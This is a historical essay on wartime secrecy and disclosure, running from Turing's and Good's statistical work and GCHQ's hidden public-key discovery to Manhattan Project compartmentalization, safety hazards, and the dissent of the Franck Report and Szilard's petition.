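Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), which an editor typeset long afterward, gives newcomers an example with made-up statistics. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or about −6 decibans. This man died in bed, as do two-thirds of heart-failure victims but only a quarter of other men. That ratio is 8/3, or 4.3 decibans. His father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his ground-floor bedroom adds 10. The evidence totals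 18.1 decibans. Subtracting 6 for the starting odds leaves 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

Hut 8 often tested whether two messages, suitably lined up, came from machines at the same setting. If they did, their letters would match about once in 17 places, against once in 26 by chance. Each match therefore adds about 1.8 decibans of evidence for the same setting, and each mismatch subtracts about 0.09. Enigma messages had at most 200 letters, and even a full overlap of 200 would yield only about 4 decibans on average. Zabell explains that Turing got more evidence from short messages by also scoring runs of several matching letters, which real language produces much more often than chance does.

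Another problem involved rare events. German naval operators picked three-letter groups from a book that listed all 17,576 possibilities and disguised them with one of nine tables. They favored some groups, so the code-breakers could try each table and see whether it turned the intercepted text into popular groups. To do this well they had to estimate the probability of every group, including those they had seen once or never. Turing's solution, now called the Good-Turing estimate, was to adjust each count $r$ to

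$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{N_{r+1}}{N_r}$$

where $N_r$ is the number of different groups that have appeared exactly $r$ times.

Suppose a sample of 100 contains 20 groups that appear once, 8 that appear twice and 4 that appear three times, with a few popular groups making up the rest. The formula counts a group seen once as 2 × 8/20 = 0.8 appearances, so its estimated probability is 0.8 percent instead of 1 percent. It counts a group seen twice as 3 × 4/8 = 1.5 appearances. It gives all the groups that have never appeared a combined probability of 20/100, or 20 percent, whereas simple counting would give them zero.

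Turing was busy with computers after the war, and Good published the ideas with his permission, always crediting him. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good gave weight of evidence a whole chapter. But he avoided the name "ban", which was linked to the naval attack, and wrote that Turing had suggested borrowing the decibel from acoustics. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), Good presented the estimate for rare events as a way to study samples of animals and possibly literary vocabulary. The journal normally printed authors' affiliations but left out Good's, which was GCHQ.

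So the mathematics became public, but without the best evidence that it worked. Good was a Bayesian statistician. Bayesians update the probability of a theory as evidence arrives, an approach that leading British statisticians then rejected. One reviewer of his book wrote that statisticians in general would not accept his approach. At a 1971 conference that Zabell attended, someone attacked Good's methods as merely theoretical, and Good could not reply that they had helped to find German submarines. Bayesian statistics recovered anyway, thanks partly to his persistence. An open account of Hut 8 might have sped up the recovery, though it is hard to say by how much.

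Personal credit was uneven too, and it helped to have colleagues who knew the secret. Trinity College, Cambridge, elected William Tutte a fellow in recognition of his work on the teleprinter cipher, and Tutte worried that the election itself might look like a breach of security. Turing's mother did not know the secret when she published a biography of him in 1959, five years after his death, so she could write only that he had been a temporary civil servant in the Foreign Office. According to Shiu, the wartime community also had a lasting benefit, because younger recruits such as Hilton found supervisors and research fields through friends they had made at Bletchley.

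### Disclosure in 1974, and Welchman's punishment

In 1973 a French general, Gustave Bertrand, revealed in a book that Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma before the war. Britain lifted its ban on discussing the wartime successes a year later, and F. W. Winterbotham described them in *The Ultra Secret*. "Ultra" was the name for the intelligence Bletchley produced.

In January 1978 the foreign secretary, David Owen, announced to Parliament that Bletchley Park veterans could now acknowledge having worked on enemy messages and describe how commanders had used the results (Hansard, 1978). Their methods remained secret under the Official Secrets Acts, and anyone planning a book, article or lecture had to consult their old department. Margaret Thatcher kept these rules when she became prime minister.

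Good followed the procedure. In 1976 the Cabinet Office cleared his first public talk about Bletchley. He discussed the computers in it but explained that nobody had told him he could mention the cryptanalysis. In 1979 he listed Turing's statistical ideas in a journal and referred to "an important classified process called Banburismus" without saying what it was. It was 2000 before he revealed how the rare-event estimate had helped against naval Enigma.

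Welchman, by contrast, decided to write a memoir after the disclosures of 1974. He had moved to the United States in 1948 and later worked on secure military communications at MITRE, a defense research organization. He published *The Hut Six Story* in 1982 without submitting it for prepublication review, and it described in detail how his section had worked. Armstrong warned Thatcher that the book went into "very considerable technical detail", some of it still classified, according to BBC News' *Margaret Thatcher warned of WW2 codebreaker 'security threat'*.

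Welchman lost his American security clearance and with it his consulting job at MITRE, and the authorities forbade him to discuss his book or wartime work with the media. Greenberg reports that the NSA and GCHQ pressured the publishers, who eventually dropped the book. In 1985, the year Welchman died of cancer, GCHQ's director, Peter Marychurch, wrote to him and accused him of damaging security. The Register's *Bletchley Park remembers 'forgotten genius' Gordon Welchman* (2015) reports that GCHQ called him "a disastrous example to others" and that he faced a threat of prosecution.

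Welchman was convinced that the breaking of Enigma held important lessons and that governments were wrong to keep them secret, according to a biographical entry reproduced by MacTutor, an online history of mathematics. German mistakes had helped make Enigma breakable, and Welchman had spent years designing communications that an enemy should not be able to exploit. His argument for publishing was close to a safety concern, since people who could not study the old mistakes might repeat them. He made it publicly, and the officials who responded were mainly concerned with the disclosure.

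### A discovery that GCHQ kept to itself

GCHQ also kept secret the first discovery of public-key cryptography, in which the key that locks a message can be public while the key that unlocks it stays private. Before that, sender and receiver had to share a secret key in advance, and delivering keys was a large expense for the armed forces. Singh (1999) recounts in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that in 1969 the military asked James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, to look into the problem.

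Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, traced his idea to a wartime telephone company report. Its unknown author had suggested that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so an eavesdropper would hear only noise. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether the receiver could also take part in encrypting written messages. Within minutes he proved that it was possible in principle, and he wrote this up in January 1970. He could not find a practical method, which he blamed on his weak number theory.

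Others at GCHQ tried for three years to solve the problem. Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory at Cambridge, joined in September 1973, learned of it about six weeks later and solved it in half an hour. In his method the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out only the product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Reversing this requires the two primes, which are hard to recover from a large product.

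With the tiny primes 3 and 5, N is 15. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the 15th power, divides the result, 32,768, by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The receiver uses the primes to work out which powers undo the encryption. Here the cube of 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 8 itself leaves 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that fits both results is 2.

Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson tried to find a flaw in this and instead found another way to agree on a key. Two people choose a number x and a modulus q, both public. One picks a secret number a, raises x to the power a, and sends the remainder when the result is divided by q. The other does the same with a secret number b. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both get the same number, which neither has sent.

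GCHQ did not use Cocks's method at the time because it needed too much computing power. American academics independently found both methods and began publishing in 1976, and their work became the basis of secure communication on the internet. Williamson wanted GCHQ to disclose its work and block an American patent application, but senior managers overruled him. In 1982 Whitfield Diffie, one of the Americans, heard a rumor and visited Ellis, who kept changing the subject. When Diffie asked him directly, Ellis said only that "you people did much more with it than we did." Managers considered an announcement in 1984 but dropped it amid the uproar over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. GCHQ published the story in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

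Cocks and Williamson were calm about losing the credit, and Cocks told Singh that people did not enter the business for public recognition. Everyone else could have lost much more, since in Singh's view GCHQ might never have revealed the work if academics had not rediscovered it.

### The defense of long secrecy

Ellis accepted the secrecy that kept him unknown. He argued that most scientists give their work value by publishing it, but that cryptography is most valuable when potential enemies know as little as possible about it. Cryptographers therefore work in closed communities large enough to maintain quality, and release a secret for the sake of history only when it has no further use. The GCHQ discovery partly supports him, since a closed group found the main ideas years before outsiders did. But the group was so small that it was stuck until a number theorist happened to join, and it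 had little idea how to use his solution.

There is also a reasonable argument for GCHQ's harsh words about Welchman. A retired code-breaker cannot know which old methods are still in use, and if veterans decide for themselves which secrets have expired, an agency cannot count on anyone's promise of secrecy. Some wartime methods stayed useful. Zabell mentions that the NSA abandoned plans for a special-purpose machine after Good showed that a surviving Colossus, a computer built for Newman's section, could be reprogrammed to do the same job. Review before publication is meant to settle such questions, but the 1978 rules would probably have required Welchman to remove most of the technical detail he thought people needed to learn from.

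The argument is weaker for general mathematics. In April 2012 GCHQ released two of Turing's wartime papers, the one on probability and a shorter one on repeated letters, after restricting them for about seventy years. The Register (2012) reported that a GCHQ mathematician identified only as Richard said the agency had now "squeezed the juice" out of them. *Alan Turing papers on code breaking released by GCHQ* (The Aperiodical, 2012) quotes him as saying that the long restriction showed how important they were to the foundations of the subject. But Good had published the deciban and the reasoning behind it in 1950, so for most of those seventy years GCHQ was mainly protecting worked examples and the fact that Turing had used the method against ciphers.

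Welchman's case is harder to judge. Greenberg suggested that GCHQ was particularly sensitive about traffic analysis, which means learning from patterns in messages without necessarily reading them. The school's research papers on that subject were still classified in 2015, so outsiders could not check whether the book had done any harm.

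## The Manhattan Project: compartments, open discussion and physical hazards, 1942 to 1946

Most people who worked on the American atomic bomb did not know even broadly what their work was for, unlike the mathematicians in Huts 6 and 8 at Bletchley Park. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army took over in 1942, had sites across the country. A laboratory in Chicago studied reactors, plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and the laboratory at Los Alamos designed the weapon. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command, wanted people at each site to know as little as possible about the others.

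### Groves's rule and his reasons

Civilians had started dividing up the work before Groves arrived. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) traces the system to Gregory Breit, whose committee had censored physics papers in 1940 and who then led early research on the bomb. Groves extended the need-to-know rule to almost everything. The Army divided up blueprints, had suppliers make and assemble equipment in different places, and spread orders for raw materials among several sellers so that none could easily guess what the materials were for (National Counterintelligence Center, *Security and the Manhattan Project*). At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials gave workers a plausible but misleading explanation of what they were making.

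The rule also applied to Congress. Officials waited until 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for a single year, to brief seven congressional leaders. The leaders then got the money approved without telling most of their colleagues about the project.

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", but he also thought it improved the work by making people "stick to their knitting" on a project that existed to produce a bomb, not to satisfy their curiosity. He had some reason to be impatient. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), he recalled his horror when he first toured the university laboratories and found that they had almost nothing an engineer could build from. The historian Stanley Goldberg, who is fairly sympathetic to this view, points out in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that the scientists'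 contribution was crucial but was only one of many that Groves had to coordinate.

Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the project by eighteen months, because people who held different parts of the case for a uranium-235 bomb could not put them together. Nobody can check that figure, and Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, conceded that the officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy but thought the secrecy had wasted talent and precious time.

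The system had a mixed record of preventing leaks. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* draws on the Army's own history, which counted over 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information. Most seem to have been careless, and employees usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, escaped detection until after the war. Los Alamos had the lowest internal barriers of the project's sites, which gives some support to Groves's case for compartments.

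### How free was Los Alamos?

Groves originally planned to put the senior scientists at Los Alamos in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the theoretical physicist he had chosen as director, liked the idea and took an Army physical. But two physicists Oppenheimer hoped to recruit, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, refused to work in a military laboratory. They argued that scientists had to be able to criticize people who outranked them.

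Groves gave way, at least for a time. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) kept the laboratory civilian until it began large-scale weapons work and handled highly dangerous material. Bacher's acceptance letter included his resignation, effective the day the Army took over, which it never did. Rabi and Bacher had the advantage of negotiating before they joined, when Groves needed them and they already had other war work.

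Edward Condon opposed compartmentalization from inside the project, with less success. Condon, who approved the release of the withheld plutonium papers in 1946, had left Westinghouse to become Oppenheimer's deputy. He resigned on April 26, 1943, after about a month. According to the historian Robert Seidel in *Here's your damned organization chart*, Condon believed the security rules would prevent effective contact with the rest of the project. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant working "with three hands tied behind your back", and he found it morbidly depressing. He did not object to building the bomb, but he expected to do more for the war at Westinghouse. Oppenheimer never managed to replace him, and Groves kept the policy.

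Within weeks, however, Oppenheimer won an exception inside the laboratory. In early May Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, proposed a weekly colloquium where staff would hear about one another's work and suggest ideas. Groves objected after Oppenheimer used the first meeting to review the whole program. Oppenheimer argued that the meetings improved effectiveness and morale, and even helped security, because people who understood the project would see why they had to keep quiet about it. Victor Weisskopf, who had tried to organize the publication pact of 1939, later argued that someone who knew only one part of the scientific problem could not be creative about it.

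Groves let the colloquium continue on certain conditions. Speakers could not discuss production schedules or other laboratories' work, and attendees needed a science degree and colleagues to vouch for them. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes a memo Oppenheimer wrote that June as an attempt at a middle ground between the complete exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's need-to-know rule.

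The degree requirement excluded many people. In May 1945 the laboratory employed just over 2,200 people, about half of them enlisted soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment, which supplied technically skilled men. Most of these soldiers and most civilian technicians could not attend. Even for those who could, the meetings may have done more for morale than for knowledge. David Hawkins, a philosopher who worked as an administrator at Los Alamos, thought so, and Groves agreed. Weisskopf said another regular meeting gave people the feeling of knowing what was going on, and that this feeling mattered even if it was an illusion.

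Thorpe and Shapin are cautious about the laboratory's reputation as a scientists' paradise. Most of the praise comes from physicists speaking after the bomb had worked, and security rules had forbidden personal journals that might have recorded other moods. Rabi reminded Weisskopf in a letter that not everyone had shared their exaltation and that people forgot the "extreme tension". Thorpe and Shapin nevertheless accept the recollections as broadly genuine, which seems right for senior scientists discussing technical problems. These scientists could take a concern directly to Oppenheimer, while most workers at Oak Ridge did not know enough about their work to be concerned.

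### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Uranium-235 goes critical when it can sustain a chain reaction. The resulting burst of radiation can kill everyone nearby, even without a bomb-like explosion. The amount needed depends heavily on whether water is present, because the hydrogen in water slows neutrons, as graphite does in a reactor. A bare metal sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram dissolved in water can be enough.

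Richard Feynman, a junior theorist at Los Alamos during the war, recounts in *Los Alamos From Below* how this nearly went wrong. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place, but the officers responsible did not know about the effect of water.

The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem when he insisted on visiting Oak Ridge to find out why its measurements of uranium-235 kept coming out wrong. The Army resisted because people there were not supposed to know what Los Alamos did with the material. During the visit, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a uranium solution, and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. They saw no reason not to. He asked whether it would explode, and the officers complained that this was the result of letting information in.

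Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found the danger was greater than Segrè had realized. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls.

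An officer told Feynman to give the engineers rules without explaining them. Feynman answered that people could not "obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works" (quoted on the blog Chemjobber, 2013). As Oppenheimer had told him to, he also warned that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff were fully informed. The colonel in charge looked out of the window for five minutes and then agreed.

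Feynman explained neutrons to the engineers, who set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. He was a gifted storyteller recalling events some thirty years later, so he may have polished the dialogue, but the Nuclear Museum also credits him with helping Oak Ridge's engineers work out how to store material safely. Oak Ridge's production plants had no criticality accident until June 1958, when uranium solution ran into a drum and irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

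This is the project's clearest case of secrecy creating a hazard. The workers could not warn anyone because they didn't know the one fact that would have alarmed them. Segrè knew it and had enough standing to insist on a visit, but he went to fix a measurement. If the measurements had been right, he might not have gone until much later.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The most frightening hazard that anyone raised never existed, but the physicists could not know that without a calculation. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion might set off fusion in the atmosphere, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and helium:

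$$^{14}\text{N} + {}^{14}\text{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\text{Mg} + {}^{4}\text{He} + \text{about 17 MeV}$$

An MeV, or million electron volts, is a convenient unit of energy for single nuclei. If this reaction heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the fusion would spread around the world.

Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, recalls that Bethe calculated that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, which settled the question within a few hours. Oppenheimer mentioned it to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and it ended up in a document sent to Washington. After that, officials kept noticing the question and sending it back to the scientists.

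Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the fullest version of the answer in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. It compares two rates. Hot air gains energy from fusion, and it loses energy because fast electrons radiate when they pass close to nuclei. Both processes depend on encounters between pairs of particles, so doubling the density of the air quadruples both, and their ratio depends only on temperature:

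$$S(T)=\frac{\text{energy lost to radiation per second}}{\text{energy gained from fusion per second}}$$

A fire can sustain itself only if S falls below 1 at some temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse under such conditions, so the physicists assumed a rate near the highest that theory allowed. According to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's official history, one such calculation showed that the reaction failed by a factor of 60 at a temperature equivalent to 3 MeV, far hotter than any fission bomb. In the 1946 report, which considered still higher temperatures, S fell to about 1.6 near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

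The margin of 1.6 was the worst case under pessimistic assumptions. The report estimated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters to heat enough air to that temperature. The ratio also left out the energy that electrons would lose by colliding with light. Even so, the report called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

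The report appeared a year after the first test, so the decision to test rested on earlier, less complete calculations that only insiders had checked. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who ran computing machines at Los Alamos, wrote in 1998 that a man asked him to check some arithmetic shortly before the test. When Hamming learned what the calculation was for, he checked it himself. The arithmetic seemed correct, but he told the man that he could not vouch for the formulas for nuclear reactions, because nobody could have done experiments at those energies. The man replied that he had asked for a check of the arithmetic, not the physics.

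The insiders also gave different accounts of how certain they had been. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had been prepared to stop the project if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such odds and insisted that ignition was impossible. In 1979 the weapons physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published an analysis in an open journal that supported him.

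Within hours, Teller's warning reached people who could act on it, because he, the man best able to answer it and the future director of Los Alamos were in the same small group. But a mistake they all shared might have gone unnoticed. The rest of the world had no say, though it would have faced the consequences too.

### Fallout from the Trinity test

On July 16, 1945, the project tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, under the code name Trinity. The planners had thought mainly about the blast. On June 16, two Los Alamos chemists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, sent the test's director, Kenneth Bainbridge, a memo about radioactive material falling from the cloud. They suggested binding the soil around the tower with concrete and oil so that the explosion would lift less dust. In early July they sent a less alarming estimate. Hirschfelder later recalled that few people believed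 their prediction of fallout but that nobody dared to ignore it.

The laboratory's doctors took the hazard seriously and drew up plans for monitoring and evacuation. One of them, James Nolan, took the plans to Groves at Oak Ridge. According to *Atomic Doctors* (2020), a book by Nolan's grandson, Groves was annoyed and asked Nolan whether he was some kind of propagandist for Hearst, the newspaper chain. An evacuation would have drawn attention to the test, and Groves was plainly worried about publicity.

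He nonetheless approved preparations. Teams with radiation meters and radios spread across the region, and about 150 soldiers waited with vehicles to evacuate nearby residents. The Army also had a false press statement ready, which blamed the flash and noise on an exploding ammunition store and added that a few civilians might have to be moved because of gas shells. Nobody told the residents to leave beforehand or even to stay indoors. On the night of the test, Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the explosion from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m. because of rain, which could have washed radioactive material down onto people.

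The cloud drifted northeast. About twenty miles away, the monitors found a canyon where radiation reached roughly 20 roentgens an hour, a level at which a day's stay could have made people seriously ill. The next day they found an occupied ranch house nearby that was missing from their maps. They decided not to evacuate anyone. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that falling dust had potentially been a very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test take place at a site with no one living within 150 miles.

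The project's leaders received the warning and changed the plans, but the people living downwind could neither object nor protect themselves. In a 2010 study of releases from Los Alamos, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention noted that nobody had properly assessed how much radioactive material those residents took in, for example from drinking collected rainwater. Warren's advice had only a temporary effect. The next American tests took place in the Pacific in 1946, but in 1951 the government began testing in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

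### Two deaths among the experts

Criticality accidents killed two men at Los Alamos, even though its staff understood criticality better than anyone. The laboratory had to find out how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, and *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) describes the wartime measurements as the first in the world with more than 100 grams of pure nuclear material. Physicists gradually surrounded a piece of metal with material that reflected neutrons back into it, and watched their counters as it came closer to critical. In June 1945 water seeped into a stack of uranium blocks and set off a reaction, an effect Feynman had explained to the engineers at Oak Ridge. Several people were exposed to radiation, none of them seriously.

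On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core. He had gone back to the laboratory after dinner, with only a guard in the room, although he was not supposed to do such work alone. His counters showed that the last brick would make the core critical. As he pulled it away, he dropped it onto the stack, and he died 25 days later.

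Louis Slotin, who had probably done more of these experiments than anyone, had an accident with the same core on May 21, 1946. He was showing a colleague how to lower a beryllium shell over the core and had removed the spacers that would have stopped the shell from closing. He was holding the gap open with a screwdriver, which slipped. Slotin died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room survived. Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* mistakenly puts Daghlian's death in this accident.

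Better information would not have saved either man. Enrico Fermi had reportedly told Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way, but Slotin continued. Nobody with authority made him stop, and the laboratory still let staff assemble cores by hand after Daghlian's death. It ended this practice after Slotin's accident, and later crews ran the experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

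## Objections to using the atomic bomb, and the price of dissent, 1944 to 1954

Emilio Segrè and Richard Feynman got the Oak Ridge plant redesigned because the Army wanted it to keep running. Scientists who objected to the bomb itself, or to dropping it on a city, were asking the Army to give up something it wanted. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for such a reason. He had arrived early in 1944 with James Chadwick's British team because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

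### Rotblat's departure

In March 1944 Rotblat was staying with the Chadwicks when General Leslie Groves came to dinner. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of men a day fighting Germany. The New York Review of Books, whose writer corresponded with Rotblat, reports that the remark shocked him but that he decided to leave only late in 1944, when Chadwick told him that Germany had no large bomb project.

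When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there showed Chadwick a thick file of evidence that Rotblat was a spy. It accused him of planning to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The rest of the file was easy to disprove because the agents had put dates on conversations that never happened. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to the New York Review, officials threatened to arrest him if he told anyone. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box containing his research notes and letters vanished from the train between Washington and New York,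 and he never got it back.

Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. French scientists on the project had caused a row between Groves and the British by wanting to visit their old chief in Paris, Frédéric Joliot, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version but "no less noble". Rotblat's objection was probably sincere, but he may have been able to leave so quickly because his departure also suited Chadwick.

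Because Rotblat was forbidden to explain himself, his colleagues did not hear his argument while the project was under way. Many of them, like him, had joined out of fear of Germany. From conversations before and after he left, he concluded that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Among those with doubts, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use, some thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers.

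### The Franck Report and the panel's reply

Doubts spread more easily in Chicago, where the laboratory had solved most of its main problems and people had time to talk. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the Army ordered the younger scientists there to meet only in twos and threes, and that they organized seminars anyway. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven on the bomb's political consequences. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg.

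*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the premise that the American monopoly could not last. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The committee argued that having more bombs than anyone else would not make the United States safe, because an attacker could strike its crowded cities without warning. Apart from an international agreement, the only defense it could suggest was to scatter the country's industry and population.

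An agreement would require trust, and the committee thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. It therefore proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still use the bomb against Japan afterward if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If no agreement was possible, the committee saw even less reason to use the bomb early, because doing so would start an arms race sooner, and the United States would gain from a delay. It admitted, however, that the public might not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen.

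The report was both dissent and a safety concern, since it objected to a planned use of the bomb largely out of concern about an arms race that nobody intended. A military censor later altered it in ink, removing one sentence and changing "million" to "thousand" where the report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket. The censor's figure was closer, since a rocket carried about a ton of explosive and the bomb was equivalent to perhaps 20,000 tons.

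Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, with a covering memo. In it, he complained that the report did not mention the lives that military use might save. Byers points out that the report did mention them, and thinks Compton meant to weaken its effect. The report was also late. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, a group of officials advising Stimson, had already concluded on June 1 that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

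The committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Its answer, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (June 16, 1945), recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that the weapon might soon be ready. The four men acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about how to use it. But they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The panel said little about the next war, which was the main concern of Franck's committee. That committee had not claimed that a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

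The panel may have been less united than its report suggests. In *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, Edward Teller (1983) wrote that Compton and Lawrence had favored a demonstration but knew too little about how the bomb worked to judge whether one was practical, and that only Oppenheimer wanted immediate use. This is weak evidence, because Teller was not on the panel and had quarreled with Oppenheimer for years.

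### Szilard's petition

Szilard had already tried to reach the White House on his own. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard got an appointment instead with James Byrnes, soon to be Harry Truman's secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

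In July Szilard turned to a petition. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), the first draft, dated July 3, called atomic bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule out using them in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. Szilard did not expect to succeed, but in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues at other sites that scientists should go on record however small their chance of changing events. He wrote that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by doing so. The project's scientists, he argued, risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

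Szilard softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated July 17, the day after the Trinity test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. It also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved even if Japan did refuse. Szilard and 69 others signed, including Eugene Wigner, a leading theoretical physicist, but many of the signers held junior posts. At least two had doctorates in mathematics, although the project employed them as associate physicists. They were William Karush, whose work on optimization later became famous, and J. Ernest Wilkins Jr., who had earned his doctorate at 19.

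Wigner took a copy of Szilard's petition to Oak Ridge. Howard Gest, who signed there as a young chemist, later searched the archives and reported in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that he had found at least 67 Oak Ridge signatures on a separate text asking for a demonstration, and about 152 across all the versions. The Army then stopped people from circulating the petition at Oak Ridge, on the grounds that it revealed a usable bomb was near. Compartmentalization had already limited the number of possible signers.

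At Los Alamos the petition depended on Teller, who received a copy from Szilard. By his 1983 account, Teller was inclined to sign but first consulted Oppenheimer, who said that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions and that the leaders in Washington were wise. Teller felt relieved but later regretted giving in so easily. He learned years later that Oppenheimer had himself just advised the government to use the bomb.

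Teller's reply to Szilard in July 1945 gives different reasons. He wrote that Szilard's objections had not convinced him, that nobody could outlaw a single weapon, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show people that another war would be fatal. But he knew that censors read the mail, and he sent Oppenheimer a copy for approval, so the letter may not have been entirely frank either. Whichever version is closer to the truth, one conversation with Oppenheimer, a respected director, was enough to keep the petition from circulating at the laboratory where people knew most about the bomb, and he did not need to forbid it.

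### Through channels

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly gave it to Compton on July 19. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Army's Manhattan District and sent it to Groves on July 25. On August 1, Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office, where an assistant put it in a secret file. Truman was still abroad after the Potsdam conference when the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

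In a memo the following year, a captain on Stimson's staff explained why the papers had gone no further. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to express their views through the scientific panel. The second reason is hard to accept, because the government had chosen the panel and the panel had rejected those views. Nichols had at least recommended forwarding the papers to the president "with the proper comments", but mainly because he thought this would make scientists with political ideas easier to control.

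After the bombings, Szilard wanted to publish the petition, which contained no technical secrets, but Groves had it classified "Secret". When Szilard asked for a reason in writing, he got a three-page letter, also stamped "Secret". Its writer did not know Groves's motive but guessed that he didn't want readers to think there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

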